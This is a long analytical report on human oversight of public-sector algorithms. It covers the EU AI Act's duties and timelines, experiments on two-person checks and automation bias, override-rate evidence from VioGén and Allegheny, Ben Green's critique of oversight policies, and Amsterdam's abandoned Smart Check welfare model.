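| Complete a conformity assessment before sale or use | Provider | Same fine, and an authority can order the system's withdrawal |
| Provide for the two-person check | Provider | Same fine |
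| Carry out the two-person check | Deployer, by following the instructions | Same maximum, but each country decides how far public bodies can be fined |
| Assign trained overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs and suspend it if it presents a risk | Deployer | As for the two-person check |
| Obtain authorisation for certain face searches | Police, as deployer | As above, and after a refusal police must stop and delete the data |
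| Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | Public bodies and companies that provide public services | No maximum fine in the Act, so national law sets the penalty |
| Register the system and its use | Provider and public deployer | A public body may not use an unregistered system |
| Investigate breaches and order corrections | Market surveillance authority | None in the Act |
| Enforce laws on equality and other rights | Rights authorities | None in the Act |

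**Classification.** The provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not "materially" influence decisions. This resembles the American "principal basis" test, except that a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. The agency in the housing benefit example therefore probably could not have avoided the rules by describing its fraud score as advice. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system, but the 2026 amendments removed the summary of those reasons from the register. Robodebt's formula would probably fall outside the Act, because the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs.

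**Conformity assessment** is the process of demonstrating that a system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses in public services, the provider assesses its own system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, explains that among the uses on the list, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as that assessor. It may later have to investigate a system it approved, which gives it a reason to defend its first decision. A provider that fully applies official technical standards can choose to assess even a biometric system itself, so outside assessments may become rarer as more standards appear.

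**The deployer's duties.** Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must give its overseers training, authority and support. It must also make sure any input data it controls is relevant, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authority. These duties would prevent an agency in ICE's position from leaving all evaluation to the agency that built its app.

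The Act does not specify who inside the agency must order a suspension. It requires providers to write down the responsibilities of their management and staff, but leaves deployers free to organise their own oversight. It regulates the sign-off panel and the external auditor in some detail, but lets an agency choose whether to have a governance board or a technical compliance officer. A compliance officer who finds a fault may still have to persuade a programme director to switch the system off. The legal duty helps the officer, because refusing would put the agency in breach.

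Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must complete a rights assessment. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them and the arrangements for human oversight. It must also set out what the body will do if those risks materialise, including how people can complain. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the body to send the results to the market surveillance authority but does not require it to wait for approval. Nor does it explicitly require a measured error rate, so an agency might describe a risk without knowing how often it occurs. The 2026 amendments let agencies reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments.

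In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue that AI can affect more rights than the 23 the Act identifies. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum, so national authorities can scrutinise a system more rigorously before a public body uses it. They have less freedom with providers, whose duties are the same across the EU so that companies can sell the same product in every member state.

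For police and migration systems, the market surveillance authority must be the national data protection authority or a body with similar independence. It can demand documents and training data and order corrections. Rights authorities, such as equality bodies, have less power under the Act. Since the 2026 amendments, they must request a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay. They keep any powers they have under other laws to question an agency directly.

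### When police need authorisation

The Act treats live facial recognition more strictly than searches of recorded images. Police may use live recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime. National law must allow it, and a judge or independent administrative authority must normally authorise each use in advance.

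For recorded images, police must request authorisation no later than 48 hours after a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person. The authorisation can come from a court or from an administrative body whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. Unlike the rule for live recognition, this one does not explicitly require the administrative body to be independent.

Police also don't need authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" when they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exception covers one of the most common kinds of face search, in which detectives have a picture from a crime scene but no name. A search of this kind led Detroit police to Robert Williams. If a country has also exempted its police from the two-person rule, officers could run such a search without a judge's approval and act after one colleague has checked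 the match.

They still could not make a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely" on the system's output. That ban might not have helped Williams, because the detective's warrant request also cited a line-up. Unlike Detroit's settlement, the Act does not require the additional evidence to be independent of the match.

### A face search that goes wrong

Suppose in 2029 police in an EU country search two million photographs for a man who robbed a pharmacy. The software returns a photograph of a baker, two trained officers confirm the match, and police hold him for two days before his phone records show he was elsewhere. Who is responsible under the Act depends on what went wrong.

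**The system was accurate, but police used it badly.** The instructions required a picture with both eyes visible, but detectives searched with a still of a man in a low cap. The police force, as deployer, is in breach because it ignored the instructions and used an unsuitable picture. The provider may share the responsibility because it must plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Police searches with poor pictures are easy to foresee, and the software could have rejected the picture.

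**Police used the system properly, but the provider built it badly.** The picture was clear, but the provider had tested the software mostly on young men and had not disclosed that it often misidentified older men. The provider is in breach and must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system. The police are not at fault unless they keep using the software after they have reason to suspect the problem, such as several similar errors. If the market surveillance authority approved the system, the Act sets no penalty for that mistake.

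**Nobody broke the rules.** The software worked as documented and both officers checked carefully, but the baker looks very much like the robber. Even good software can find such a lookalike when it searches two million photographs. In this case, the Act holds no one responsible. The baker would have to rely on the rules of criminal procedure, under which a prosecutor or judge may have to justify the arrest.

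The two-person rule can also direct blame at the wrong people. The log would identify the two officers who confirmed the match, but the Act does not require the force to record which manager set how many matches they had to check per shift. If the force disciplined only the officers, they would be a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, blamed for a mistake over which they had limited control.

The baker can complain to the market surveillance authority. He can also ask the police to explain the software's role in the decision, unless another law restricts this right. The Act doesn't entitle him to compensation, so he would have to seek it under national law or data protection law.

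### Fines that may not apply and a register the public cannot read

A private provider could face the full fine, but each member state decides "to what extent" its authorities can fine public bodies such as the police, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. One country could fine its police for ignoring the instructions while another imposes no fine for the same breach. Even if a fine is possible, the money may just move from one state account to another, as it did in the Netherlands. The EU's own institutions and agencies can be fined up to €1.5 million for a banned use and up to €750,000 for other breaches, according to a summary by the law firm CMS.

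An order to correct or withdraw a system would probably affect a police force more than a fine would, since the force would lose a tool it relies on. But an authority has to learn of the problem first, and the public will have little information to give it.

The Act creates an EU database of high-risk systems, most of which the public can search. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and the responsible national authorities can read. Even these entries leave out the description of the system's data and logic, and the summary of the rights assessment. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of a system's weaknesses could help criminals evade it. Hiding that a police force has a particular type of system is harder to justify.

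Police must document each search of recorded images in the case file and report every year on their use of these systems to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. The reports can leave out sensitive operational data, and the Act does not require police to publish them. Detroit, by contrast, publishes weekly counts of its searches. An EU country can require its police to do the same, since the Act allows stricter national rules on face searches.

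### What applies in December 2026

As of December 2026, the two-person rule and most of the other duties in the table do not yet apply, because the amendments postponed them by 16 months.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, including the limits on live facial recognition | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged, so in force |
| National authorities and penalties | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged, so in force |
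| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including the two-person rule, trained overseers, the rights assessment and authorisation for searches of recorded images | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems | August 2, 2030 | Unchanged |

The amendments did not postpone the sections on conformity assessment and registration, but these can have little effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply. Public bodies already have to help their staff learn about AI, but since July 2026 the Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

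Agencies have more time to comply for systems they already use when the duties begin on December 2, 2027. A police force that starts using facial recognition one day earlier has 32 months, until August 2, 2030, unless the system's design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council also extend this grace period to later copies of the same model, provided that someone in the EU lawfully had the first copy before December 2, 2027. An agency that wants to delay the duties as long as possible therefore has a reason to buy an existing model instead of a newer one.

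### Reasons for the delay and objections to it

The European Parliament and Council give two main reasons: technical standards were late, and countries had been slow to set up authorities to enforce the rules. Without standards, providers would have had to work out what "accurate" or "effectively overseen" meant. This would have cost more, and countries might have interpreted the rules differently. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

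This is a good reason to give providers more time, but a weaker one for the police and other deployers. A police force does not need a technical standard to ask a judge for authorisation, record a search in the case file or have a second officer examine a match. Overseers do need adequate instructions from the provider, and the annual reports need an authority to receive them, but the EU could have postponed only the duties that depend on these. Guidance on oversight is also available, for example in the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

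Other critics of the delay think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only gained time. In her view, the amendments do not solve the original problem of overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. This is a fair complaint for providers, because most of the same duties will take effect in 2027. The European Parliament and Council maintain that the amendments do not reduce the level of protection. That may be true once the duties apply, but a person whom police wrongly identify from a recorded image before December 2027 cannot rely on them.

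## Experiments on whether human approval catches errors

How many errors the European Union's two-person rule or Detroit's chain of approvals can catch depends on whether the checkers tend to miss the same errors, how much time they have, and how hard they work when they know others are checking too.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Suppose four people check a decision in turn, and each misses one error in ten. If one person's miss doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that an error passes all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If all four rely on the same file and miss the same errors, one error in ten still passes, because the last three checks catch nothing that the first missed.

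Most approval chains probably fall in between. In the middle column of this table, half of each person's misses happen because something is missing from the file, such as a payslip nobody requested, and the other half are independent lapses.

| Number of checkers | Errors that pass if misses are independent | If half the misses are shared | If all misses are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
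| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% | 10% |

If half of each checker's misses are shared by all the others, four checkers let through about 500 times as many errors as four independent checkers would. Adding a fifth would make almost no difference, but one person who had the missing payslip would catch about as many errors as four people without it.

Reviewers also need enough time. A reviewer with 200 cases in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, including opening the file and recording the decision. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one person can do 42 a day, and the agency needs almost five reviewers. Adding a second approval without hiring anyone would leave about one minute for each check.

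### Checkers who know they are not alone

The arithmetic assumes that people work as hard in a group as they do alone. Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort in a group. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, people are more likely to loaf if they believe that nobody can identify their contribution or that the group can do without it. An official whose signature is one of several could easily believe both.

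*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment in which 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw data, in 144 trials. People who believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses completed 85 full checks on average, compared with 112 for people working alone. When a diagnosis was counted as checked if either partner had checked it, pairs reached 125, which was not significantly more than people working alone. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured checking effort rather than missed errors.

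Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments, this time with failures to detect. When people working in pairs expected only their joint performance to count, they individually found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair did no better than one person. But when they expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and pairs found more failures than individuals.

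In theory, loafing can make a long chain of checkers worse than a single one. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, a political scientist, in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15 per cent. Two or three people still do better than one, but larger groups eventually do worse. Suppose one person alone catches 90 per cent of errors, and each extra colleague takes 15 percentage points off everyone's rate. Two people then catch about 94 per cent of errors, and five catch about 83 per cent.

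More recent results favour second checks. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search 320 simulated breast scans for a hidden letter E, which appeared in a tenth of the images. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, second inspectors could not see what the first had found. People working alone found 40 per cent of the letters, while pairs found 71 per cent, slightly more than expected from two independent searchers.

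In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, as if the partner had tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. Even so, pairs found 67 per cent of the letters in the final quarter, while people working alone found 36 per cent.

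The two people who must confirm a face match under the EU rule have a similar task, since either can stop the match. But the pairs in Cymek's experiments also raised about two to three times as many false alarms as people working alone. In face matching, these would be correct matches that an examiner rejected. Pairs also spent about twice as long on each image. The experiments did not test individuals given twice the time, so some of the benefit may come from the extra time rather than the second person. Earlier studies that Cymek reviews found more loafing when second checkers saw a reliable partner's results and had other tasks to do at the same time, as many officials do.

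### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. Reviewers make commission errors when they act on a wrong output despite contrary evidence, as the reviewer who stopped the hospital cleaner's housing benefit did. They make omission errors when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. People can also rely on a system too little. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen a system make mistakes ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are. They note that research on automation bias mostly concerns diagnosis, such as a pilot working out what a warning means, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions of what people will do.

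Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias in government decisions. In the first, 605 people received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about a group. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither a preference for the algorithm's advice nor this effect of stereotypes. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. Participants may have trusted the algorithm and the expert equally but too much, so these results do not establish that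 they were good at rejecting bad advice.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. Most of the researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to receive a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

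The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups:

- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 had advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory model as often as the others followed the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model reversed it and also put Italian applicants at a disadvantage. But even when a model rated one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

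The professionals often disagreed with the advice, but their disagreements did not filter out the discrimination. The experiment may understate what officials can do, because the professionals saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic model used, and could not phone a referee or open another file. The stakes were also low, at a few euros per person.

### Wrong scores in Pennsylvania

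Staff on a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gives most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. If the tool scored a child's risk of being removed from home at 18 or higher, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

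The county later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, causing the tool to display wrong scores. Most were close to the correct score, but some errors changed whether a case needed the supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had decided. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed approval to depart from it.

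Staff had listened to the call and could look up the family's records. If the tool had counted a parent's previous cases as zero, staff could see the real number. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarizes the research and says this access helped them make better-informed decisions.

This is better evidence for human approval than a laboratory test, because real staff were deciding real cases. But a "wrong" score was one that differed from what the tool should have displayed, and the correct score was only a prediction, so the comparison does not establish that children were safer as a result. The fault also left the original records intact. If the records had been wrong, the errors would have affected both the staff's decisions and the tool's scores, as in the table's column for shared misses.

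### What an override rate can and cannot prove

Outside experiments, the usual evidence is the override rate, or how often officials depart from a system's output. One of the best-known figures comes from VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of further attacks on women who have reported domestic violence. Officers enter a woman's answers to a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but not lower it, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

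Officers in Spain accepted the VioGén software's result about 95 per cent of the time, according to a New York Times article reprinted as The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) attributes it to a 2014 study, so the later reports may be repeating that measurement, not confirming it. All three give the figure for the original system. In January 2025, Spain announced VioGén 2, which requires more information about each woman and can no longer label anyone as facing no risk.

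Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, attributes the high acceptance rate partly to anchoring, in which people judge later information against the first value they see. Each level also comes with a ready-made set of police measures, which makes accepting it easier than changing it. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early stages, told ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces bias in their judgements.

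The 95 per cent figure cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose a system produces 2,000 scores, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each change 100 scores. One studies every file and the other picks scores at random, but both leave 95 per cent of the scores unchanged.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Scores accepted | 1,900 (95%) | 1,900 (95%) |
| Wrong scores corrected | 90 | 5 |
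| Right scores changed | 10 | 95 |
| Errors left after review | 20 | 190 |

The careful reviewer and the random one both have an override rate of 5 per cent, but the careful one removes most of the errors while the random one almost doubles them. An agency should expect a low override rate when good reviewers check an accurate system, but it would also see one if reviewers approved outputs without really reviewing them (rubber-stamping).

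A change in the rate can be more revealing. Eticas's audit, quoted in the AI Incident Database, found that officers raised the risk level even less often when they felt overworked. There is no obvious reason for the software to make fewer mistakes on busy days, so this suggests officers were missing cases they would otherwise have caught.

To measure how well people review, an agency needs cases where it knows the right answer, and these can be hard to find. If police protect a woman whom VioGén rates as high-risk and nobody attacks her, the score may have been too high or the protection may have worked. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the people who build a hiring system and the people who oversee it may also disagree about what a fair result would be. They conclude that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove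 automation bias in a legal case.

A high override rate does not prove good oversight either. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites studies of American judges who often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention. Judges also made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. By contrast, police in London trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

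### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Most were laws or bills, and ten concerned controversial risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by what they asked of the human:

- Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does.
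- Fourteen emphasised officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm.
- Seven required human input to be "meaningful".

He argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding an approver who does almost nothing. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and in most of the studies he reviews, they tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. None of the policies defines "meaningful" precisely. They suggest overseers should understand the algorithm, but experiments have found that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

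Green also claims that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias but let judges consult the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that cannot change a sentence, and that if it can change one, the court should have examined whether it was accurate enough to do so.

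An agency that has staff review an algorithm's output can take credit for the algorithm's accuracy and blame the staff for its errors. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" that a human had to review. Such staff risk becoming a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term, cited by Green, for people who are blamed when a system they had little control over fails.

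He does not propose removing the humans. Instead, before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it would have to publish a written justification and have it approved:

1. **Justify the algorithm.** The agency rules out uses that violate basic rights. It then considers how reliable the algorithm is and how much individual judgement the decision needs. A reliable algorithm may largely automate a decision with clear rules, but an unreliable one should have no part in a decision that needs a lot of judgement.
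2. **Justify the oversight.** If people and software are to decide together, the agency tests whether people can catch the algorithm's errors and whether decisions improve. It starts with members of the public in a laboratory, moves on to the staff who would do the work, and keeps monitoring after launch.
3. **Obtain democratic approval.** The public or an elected body reviews the justification and can refuse. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

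Under these rules, before the model stopped anyone's payments, the housing benefit agency would have had to test its reviewers on some files with scores it knew to be wrong, allowing four minutes per file. If the reviewers had missed many of the errors, the agency would have had reason to change the review or abandon the model. The EU's two-person rule requires two people to check a match but sets no minimum for the errors they must catch.

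### Replies to Green

Some defenders of oversight take a position close to Green's. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* points out that people sometimes correct machines, for example when drivers take over from an autonomous car in danger. Because oversight can fail, the article recommends testing it rather than abandoning it. Walter (2023) likewise recommends human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the given case. The main difference is that Green also wants the agency to prove that it should use the algorithm at all.

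*Better together* links human oversight to fairness, which it takes to include accountability and empathy. A person who has lost a benefit may reasonably want an official to listen and to answer for the decision, even if the official makes as many mistakes as the software. This is a good argument for a hearing or a named caseworker, but it does little to support having someone the claimant never meets sign the file.

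The Allegheny findings are the hardest for Green to explain. He acknowledges them but contrasts them with other research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. The findings may conflict partly because the hotline staff could check the facts behind a score, unlike the professionals in the European Commission's experiment. If so, agencies should ask what information a particular group of reviewers can see before deciding whether their oversight is useful, and Green's tests would help them find out.

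His third step is less certain to work, because a democratically accountable committee also approved Robodebt. A city council would need the test results, including how many errors the reviewers missed, and enough time to question them.

### What makes an approval step work

This research suggests that the time reviewers have for each case matters, but it doesn't establish how many minutes they need. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks appeared to make people rely more on a system, and the overworked Spanish officers fit that pattern. An agency could find its own minimum by giving reviewers the same test files with different time limits.

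The evidence from real decisions is strongest for giving people independent information, which Allegheny's staff had. Order may matter too, as Green concedes that people can make better use of an algorithm when they have to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The case for hiding a first checker's result from the second is weaker, since Cymek's pairs found about as many targets whether or not the second checker could see it.

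Reviewers also need the power to refuse. Allegheny's staff had it, while Spanish officers have it only when they think a risk level is too low. But the American judges' decisions suggest that formal power is not enough. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals and found that they were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

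In the experiments on pairs, the prospect of individual feedback stopped people loafing, which supports giving feedback on errors. Practice alone may not help. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that pilots and audits of anti-fraud tools should examine how staff use the scores as well as the model's accuracy.

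Airports already insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans so that screeners see more of the rare items they are looking for. A benefits agency could similarly plant a few files with known errors among its real ones, stop any action on them, and tell reviewers afterwards which errors they had missed. The agency would then know how many errors its reviewers catch, which it cannot learn from an override rate.

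## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a system its reviewers helped to stop

Amsterdam did much of what Green recommends. It built a model to select welfare applications for investigation, measured how fairly its staff were already making those selections, tested the model on real applicants, and abandoned it in November 2023. The city also gave several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Their investigation appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the statistics.

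### What a flag led to

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the person's home unannounced. The investigation may delay the first payment. According to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

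Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) was supposed to take over from caseworkers the task of selecting cases to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them justified, and less bias. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up contributions from characteristics, so staff can see what raised a score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

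A flag did not stop a benefit. The city's entry in the national register, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists three human steps:

1. An enforcement employee checked whether the flagged application really needed investigation.
2. If it did, a second employee investigated and gave an opinion.
3. A third employee, from the department that pays benefits, made the decision.

Çapkurt (2025) adds in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* that the first employee worked through a checklist of six questions. One was whether the model's three most important data points clearly suggested a problem. The city told people about the algorithm on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did. It is unclear from the published documents whether the city told flagged applicants why the model had selected them.

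### A vote, a veto or a voice

| Person or body | Part in the project | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Development team | Built and tested the model, and wanted about 12 more months after the pilot | Voice |
| Deloitte, a consultancy | Reviewed the project and approved of it | Voice |
| Data protection officer and Personal Data Commission | Reviewed the project and approved of it | Voice |
| Participation Council, up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates | Advised the city to stop in March 2022 | Voice |
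| Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and outside adviser | Advised the city to stop in November 2023 | Voice |
| Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs | Ended the project in November 2023 | Veto |
| City council | Learned of the pilot in March 2023 and agreed to end the project in April 2024 | No vote on the pilot, but a say in the final decision |

An alderman is a member of the city's executive, which answers to the elected council. The Personal Data Commission is an independent body that advises the executive and normally publishes its advice (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Reglement van de Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam*, 2021). The commission gave its advice on the welfare model in May 2023, according to *De Commissie Persoonsgegevens Amsterdam* (Janssen, 2025). The city says the pilot began in April, so even a veto from the commission would have come too late to prevent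 it.

The Participation Council got involved much earlier, when city staff presented the plan to it in late 2021, and it remained unconvinced after two more meetings. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's own account, the council objected that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. It also considered the data processing disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

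The developers used the council's advice to improve the design, removing age and reducing the number of variables. They kept working on the system even though the council's main point was that the city should not build it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to support the idea.

The elected city council could have settled that disagreement, but Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the executive was informing the council of the pilot rather than asking it to vote. By then the city had been working on the model for years.

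### The bias tests

Before the pilot, the team ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The team also tested the caseworkers' selections for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model.

The city's main measure was the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because it wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall equally on all groups.

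| Selection | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More wrong flags for Dutch nationals | More for women |
| First model | 30% more for non-Dutch applicants, and almost twice as many for non-Western nationalities as for Western ones | 14% more for men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Still more for men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | More for Dutch nationals | 22% more for women |

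The team corrected the first model by reweighting the training data, which means changing how much each past case counts when the model learns. The team gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones among cases that had needed investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. The model therefore learned a weaker link between problems in an application and characteristics that were more common among non-Western applicants. The team did not reweight the data for gender.

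### Why correcting one bias can worsen another

Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results by nationality. The same results favour different groups depending on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |

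Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, including 177 who needed no investigation. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 346, including 137 wrongly. Suppose the city equalised its chosen measure by no longer flagging 100 of the non-Dutch applicants, 40 of them wrongly flagged. Both groups would then have 137 wrong flags per 1,000 applicants.

But the gap in the share of wrong flags would grow, with about 32 per cent wrong for non-Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for Dutch applicants. The model would also miss 60 applications that needed investigation.

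A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still be more likely to be wrongly flagged than a Dutch one. The percentages imply that about 403 in 1,000 non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 530 in 1,000 Dutch applicants. If 137 in every 1,000 applicants from each group were wrongly flagged, that would be 34 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 26 per cent of the Dutch ones. As long as the groups differ in the share of applicants who need investigation, a model that wrongly flags some applicants cannot equalise all three measures. That difference may itself be partly an error, because it depends on staff judgements that the city admitted were open to interpretation.

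Correcting bias against one group can also harm another, because people belong to several groups at once and the model uses the same characteristics for everyone. Among applicants who needed no investigation, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged, and reweighting by nationality widened that gap. The city had not checked for bias against parents. De Zwart warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Such bias is harder to detect in more narrowly defined groups because they contain fewer people.

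### What happened in the pilot

The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says it began in June. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26 per cent, according to Çapkurt.

Accounts of Smart Check's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to uncover a problem than those under the old process. Before the pilot, the city's tests had suggested a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy. Openresearch.amsterdam says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the city's final evaluation also concluded that its selection was more effective.

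Both accounts could be right if the city was counting false positives as a share of investigations. Suppose the old process led to 100 investigations, 50 of them needless, and the new one to 150, 70 of them needless. The needless share would fall from 50 to 47 per cent, but 20 more people would be investigated needlessly. Since the city had set out to investigate fewer people, that would still be a failure. The comparison is also weak because the model replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the two did not select from the same applications.

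The system probably produced too many flags because more than half the cases in its training data had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the welfare population. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the 0.56 threshold.

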